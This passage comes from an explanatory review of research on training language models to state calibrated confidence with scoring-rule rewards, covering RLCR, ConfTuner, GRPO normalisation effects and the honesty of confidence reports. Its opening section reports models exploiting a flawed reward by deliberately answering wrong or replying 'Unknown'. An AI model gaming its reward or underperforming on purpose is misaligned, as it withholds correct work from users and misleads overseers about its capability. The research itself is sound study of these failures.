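| Brier alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logarithmic alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bonus and logarithmic | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Bonus and double Brier | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
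| Bonus and Brier | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Bonus and small logarithmic | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

Rewarding confidence alone drove accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset. With the bonus and the full logarithmic score, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell by about two thirds on easy questions and nine tenths on hard ones, as expected if the model gave up mostly where it was likely to fail. Some replies late in training were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy less on HotpotQA-Modified, which also fits the theory, since deliberately answering wrong then raises the expected reward only when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. The ordinary Brier score with the bonus kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training.

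The theory was worse at predicting where a faulty reward would cause harm. Bonus and logarithmic training wiped out accuracy on DeepMath but lowered it only slightly on HotpotQA and BigMath, even though many BigMath problems were hard enough for deliberate errors to earn a higher reward. Tan and colleagues do not explain when models learn to exploit the loophole, leaving that to future work. They also warn that a model may stop trying to answer some questions correctly while its overall accuracy is rising, so developers should check accuracy at each level of difficulty.

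A safe reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. The reward averaged over abstention thresholds passes the test, but training with it gave an accuracy of only 0.33 on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 0.53 for correctness-only training. Its incentive to improve may have been too weak. When the model has a 10% chance of being right, each extra percentage point adds about 0.001 to the expected reward, compared with 0.002 for the Brier version and 0.01 for correctness alone.

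The last row of the table shows that the logarithmic score can be safe if its weight is small enough. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and kept the bonus at 1. At that weight, the loophole exists only for confidences below 1/203. The model chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the scorer converted 0 to 1/202, so the model could not report a confidence that low. Clipping the confidence at 1/203 would have the same effect. If it were clipped at one in a million instead, the weight would have to be below about 0.07.

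Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B) on fewer datasets, with largely similar results. All three models are small, and the outcome depends on how stable the training is. The theory assumes one answer that is either right or wrong, so it doesn't cover partial credit. Grading errors could also carry over into the confidence the model learns.

It also doesn't settle what a model should do when a question can't be answered from the information given. If the grader marks "not enough information" as wrong, the Brier reward with its bonus gives that reply 0 at best, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average. The model should therefore always guess and report low confidence. If the grader marks that reply as correct, the model should give it with high confidence instead.

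## Whether models trained on a proper score report truthfully

Training on a proper score gives a model an incentive to report its confidence truthfully, which prompting does not. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a program gives each one a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make replies with higher rewards more likely. Developers train on a scoring rule by using the negative of its penalty as the reward. Experiments have tested how honest the resulting reports are and whether they stay accurate on new kinds of question.

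### Training on the Brier score

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). It uses the reward described earlier, a point for a right answer minus the Brier score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to reason, answer, analyze what might be wrong, and then state a confidence. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward for right answers only. They then trained a separate classifier to predict which of that copy's answers were right.

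The table shows results on HotpotQA and average results on six question sets that differ from the training data and cover trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA Brier | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar Brier | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
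| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness reported near certainty on almost every answer. On HotpotQA, its ECE equaled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50. RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from lower confidence overall. Always reporting 62.1% confidence would have scored 0.235, so telling right answers from wrong ones accounts for only about 0.025 of the drop from 0.37 to 0.21. Still, the model probably learned more than a single average confidence to report. Two thirds of its training questions lacked at least one passage needed for the answer, while the HotpotQA test questions included them all, so a fixed confidence that suited the training questions would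 have been too low on the test.

The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. RLCR's ECE on them was 0.21, less than half that of correctness-only training, but confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average. The separate classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but fell behind on unfamiliar questions. In a second experiment, which trained on maths problems, the classifier did slightly better than RLCR on familiar problems, with a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.17.

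The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis, and its replies were less than half as long.

### Training the confidence alone

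RLCR learns from the one confidence that each reply happens to contain. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead scored every confidence the model could have stated. The model answers a question and begins a line with "Confidence:". At that point it has a probability of writing each whole number from 0 to 100. If *x*ᵢ is the probability of writing *i*, after normalising over these numbers, and *y* is the outcome, the loss is

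*x*₀(*y* − 0)² + *x*₁(*y* − 0.01)² + … + *x*₁₀₀(*y* − 1)²

Training directly lowers the average Brier penalty the model would get if it drew its confidence many times for the same answer, without having to sample confidences and compare their rewards.

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, writing *i* has an expected penalty of (*i*/100 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to *p*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a model that writes 60 half the time and 80 the other half has an expected penalty of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for always writing 70.

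Li and colleagues trained three open models on HotpotQA. The table gives each model's ECE before and after training. The last two columns are averages over four other sets of questions.

| Model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Other sets before | Other sets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

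All three models were trained with the same loss on questions from the same source, but Qwen remained badly calibrated even on HotpotQA. A proper loss determines which report is best, but not how close training gets to it. After training, the models still had ECEs of 0.20 to 0.35 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Some of what they learned from training on percentages did carry over to a new format, as their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better when they had to choose between "high", "medium" and "low".

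For Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B by reinforcement learning with a clipped logarithmic reward, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Replies in the wrong format received −3. Before training, the model was right on 63% of TriviaQA questions, but its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.586. Agreement among its repeated answers was already a much better guide to whether an answer was right, with an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that training substantially improved the stated confidence, including on tasks outside the training data.

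The confidence is again a forecast of the grader's verdict, and that verdict can be wrong. This grader accepted or rejected a TriviaQA answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, using a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. "University of Oxford" shares two of its three words with "University of Cambridge", an overlap of 0.67, so a grader working purely by this rule would accept one for the other.

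### How an optimiser can undo a proper rule

Developers can choose a proper reward and still train a model to exaggerate its confidence, because the optimiser may alter the rewards before using them. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, draws several replies to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes replies with a positive result more likely.

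Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model forecasts it once at 0.6 and once at 0.8. Both forecasts are equally far from the true probability, so their expected Brier scores should be equal.

| | Report of 0.6 | Report of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the event happens | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Reward if it doesn't | −0.36 | −0.64 |
| Expected result after subtracting the average | 0 | 0 |
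| Expected result after also dividing | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The higher report, 0.8, wins by a small margin 70% of the time and loses by a larger margin 30% of the time. Normally, the larger losses outweigh the more frequent wins, so exaggeration lowers the average score. With two replies, however, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, so the size of the loss no longer matters. Training then makes 0.8 more common. If the model later produces 0.8 and 0.9, training favours 0.9 for the same reason, although it is further from the true probability of 0.7.

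Larger groups have the same problem when their reports are close together. After the division, each reply's result is roughly proportional to how far its report is above the group's average if the event happens, or below it if the event doesn't. Absolute error gives the same incentive, which is always to report 0 or 1. Replacing the Brier score with another smooth proper rule doesn't help, because the division removes the differences in slope that made the rule proper.

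Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in two experiments with a logarithmic reward. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers. In place of a language model, it used a table of adjustable probabilities for reporting each value from 0.01 to 0.99. With the division, the table learned to report 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for the rest. In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether disturbing one gene in a cell would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity.

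| | Artificial data ECE | Artificial data accuracy | Gene experiments ECE | Gene experiments accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without it | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |

Accuracy, meaning how often the outcome that the model considered likelier occurred, was almost the same with and without dividing by the spread, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two other algorithms that don't divide by the spread, RLOO and PPO (which Rewarding Doubt used), also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

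Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. Let *p*ₖ be the true probability of outcome *k*, and *s*ₖ the standard deviation of the rewards the model's various reports would get if *k* happened. With a large group, the division makes the optimiser push the model's reports towards

(*p*ₖ/*s*ₖ) / (*p*₁/*s*₁ + *p*₂/*s*₂ + …)

instead of *p*ₖ. (The full formula adds a small constant to each *s*ₖ to avoid dividing by zero.) In the example with reports of 0.6 and 0.8, the standard deviations are 0.06 and 0.14, so the formula moves the target from 0.7 to 0.84. The target moves again as the reports change, and it stays at the true probabilities only if all the standard deviations are equal.

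With three or more outcomes, the model need not become overconfident. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the target becomes 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the target becomes 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, and the model learns to favour the second outcome even though the first is more likely.

To test this, Ye and colleagues trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air, with and without the division, to search the news and forecast events. Under a Brier reward, the average Brier score, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Under a logarithmic reward, the averages were 0.779 and 0.687. The untrained model had scored 0.731, so training with the division seems to have made the forecasts worse.

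The first comparison overstates the effect on forecasts. The model trained with the division gave 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, each of which received the maximum penalty, while the other model gave 3. Excluding unusable forecasts would shrink the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. Both models in the logarithmic pair gave few unusable forecasts, so their gap stays at about 0.09. In both pairs, most of the damage was to calibration, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

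The analysis assumes that all replies in a group share one outcome, as they do when a model forecasts an outside event. In RLCR, each reply has its own answer, so a group may contain both right and wrong replies. This makes the effect of the division harder to predict, but Damani and colleagues still left it out.

### One model trained on five rules

Turtel and colleagues also left out the division when they compared five proper rules as rewards. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, using the same settings for every rule. They then tested each version on 965 other events, with five forecasts per event.

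| Reward | Brier | ECE | AUROC | Tokens per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Weighted towards one half | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Every reward improved on the untrained model. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so reporting that figure every time would have scored 0.204.

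The five rules weight errors differently, so a limited amount of training corrects different errors first under each rule. The rule weighted towards one half puts only 0.4% of its weight on thresholds below 0.2, compared with 20% for the Brier score. It therefore gives forecasts of 5% and 15% almost the same score, which matters when most events don't happen. That may explain why the model trained with this rule was the worst calibrated of the five.

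Models with similar scores also made different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement over the untrained model into less systematic bias, more information about what would happen, and less random noise. With the Brier reward, the reduction in bias was worth 5.8% of the untrained model's score, the added information 3.7%, and the reduction in noise 0.4%. With the logarithmic reward, the figures were 6.1%, 1.3% and 2.6%. Noise would matter less to a user who can average many forecasts than to one who acts on a single forecast.

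Most of these results come from one training run per rule, so small differences may be luck. When Turtel and colleagues trained three new versions with each of the two leading rules, the logarithmic versions had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.165 against 0.166. The three Brier versions ranged from 0.164 to 0.168, a wider spread than the gap between the two rules' averages. The rules still differed in error types, with the Brier reward producing more information and the logarithmic reward producing less bias and noise.

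### What the trained confidence follows

A lower score doesn't show how a model arrives at its confidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied this with ten open models and multiple-choice questions on arithmetic, medicine and a range of academic subjects. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the right option. The researchers used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to reduce the squared error of that prediction. A small added component read the prediction from the model's internal state, so the model didn't write a number.

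Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between the internal prediction and accuracy was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. Part of this increase may come from measuring the internal prediction instead of stated confidence.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with consistency, a measure of how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Accuracy and consistency usually rise together, but a model that reliably picks a wrong option has low accuracy but high consistency. If it gives one wrong option a probability of 95% and divides the rest equally among the other three, its accuracy is 0.02 and its consistency is 0.82.

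On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

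Whether a model's predictions follow accuracy or consistency seems to depend more on how familiar the questions are than on their subject. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on new arithmetic problems, but followed consistency on medical and academic questions. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions tended to be closer to consistency when the question was further from the training data. Models also learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

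The squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the accuracy, so training rewarded the use of consistency only as far as it predicted accuracy. But consistency is a good guide to accuracy for a model that is usually right, and it is available for every question. The models were fairly small and answered without reasoning, so the result may not hold for larger models that reason before they state a confidence. The result is one possible explanation for why RLCR and ConfTuner worked better on familiar questions.

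### Whether the reports are honest

A report is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, but a scoring rule compares it only with the outcome. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models for self-consistency, calls calibration a form of introspective self-description. That description fits confidence based on consistency, which depends on the model's own state. Yax and colleagues call this first-person metacognition. They call metacognition third-person when an observer who had watched the model answer similar questions could make the same prediction.

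Other evidence also suggests that good calibration doesn't require introspection. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) discusses work by Xiao and colleagues in which models predicted whether other models' answers were right. These predictions were at least as well calibrated as the answering models' own confidence.

A confidence report that better reflects a model's internal state can be less useful. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong drug dose and reports 80% confidence may be describing its own state accurately, but it misleads the user. A model that reports 30% because its answers about doses are usually wrong gives a better warning, even if nothing in its state marks this particular answer as doubtful. Calling the second report dishonest would be too strict, since a doctor who lowers her confidence because of her past mistakes is being sensible.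 People may also resemble the first model. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

Even without a theory of belief, we can check whether a model's reports agree with each other. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the confidences of the distinct answers. When only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. For the RLCR model, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions. At least some of those confidences must have been too high, though this doesn't show whether the model misreported an estimate or had a poor one.

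The model is also rewarded only during training. After that, it states a confidence because training made such reports likely, and nothing penalises it for a bad number on a new kind of question. It is therefore safer to call the model "calibrated on questions like these" than "honest". Before making the same claim about a new subject, developers should test the model on that subject, especially on questions where it gives the same wrong answer every time.
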